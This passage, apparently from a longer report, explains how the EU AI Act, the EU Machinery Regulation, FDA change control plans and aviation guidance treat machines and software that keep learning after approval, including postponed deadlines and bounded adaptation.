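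Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, which is the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, when a high-risk system undergoes a substantial modification. Changes that a system makes by learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

This exception is hard to apply to adaptation to novelties, because a developer can't describe in advance the response to something nobody anticipated. But the developer can limit the range of possible changes without knowing what will cause them. PARTS, the system that lets a small network correct a robot's movements by at most a few millimetres, fits this approach well, because engineers can test the extremes beforehand. If a damaged robot were free to replace its walk with a hop, the possible changes would be much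 harder to describe in advance. The robot might then need a new assessment if the change affected its compliance with the Act.

The EU has postponed these duties. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the requirements for high-risk systems. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices and lifts, that already fall under certain EU safety laws. The postponed requirements include Article 15 and the provider's duty to carry out the Article 43 assessment.

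Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to publish detailed standards. Developers who follow these standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date generally come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. It is less clear how this rule applies to a system that keeps learning, since its behaviour can change a lot while its design stays the same.

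### Machines, medical devices and aircraft

The maker of an inspection robot also has to follow the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which is due to apply from January 2027. The regulation allows "self-evolving behaviour" within limits. As adopted, it requires manufacturers to consider in their risk assessment any foreseeable hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in intended ways. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and range of movement, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the limits of its safety functions in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

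The rules are stricter if a learning component itself performs a safety function, such as detecting people and stopping the robot. Changing the robot's gait for efficiency might not count as one. If a safety component has self-evolving behaviour based on machine learning, an independent body must take part in its assessment. The regulation also requires the machine to keep a log of new versions of its safety software for five years after installation, and data on safety-related decisions for one year. These records would help establish what was running when an accident happened.

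Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the law postponing parts of the AI Act also amended the Machinery Regulation and the EU's main aviation regulation. Robot makers therefore need to check the current text of these laws. Whether the AI Act's own requirements for high-risk systems also apply to a particular robot depends on the amended laws and on what the robot does.

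In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers change an approved medical device without a new application each time, as long as the changes follow a plan that the agency has already reviewed. Congress authorized these plans, called predetermined change control plans, in 2022. FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. The guidance covers both updates that software makes automatically and updates that people install, and it allows updates to differ between hospitals.

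For example, the maker of a program that detects strokes in brain scans could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and to install a new version only if it still detected at least 95% of strokes in a set of scans reserved for testing. Teaching the program to detect tumours would fall outside that plan. The software can therefore learn in use, but the manufacturer has to decide beforehand what it may learn and which tests it must pass. The rules for US road vehicles rely less on advance approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator acts when it finds a defect.

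Aviation guidance is the most restrictive of these. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that developers train and freeze before approval. A manufacturer therefore cannot use it to show that an aircraft that learns in flight is safe, though the exclusion does not make such learning illegal. Engineers can still retrain a model on recordings from earlier flights and seek approval for the new, frozen version. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap likewise distinguishes between systems that have finished learning and systems that continue to learn in use.
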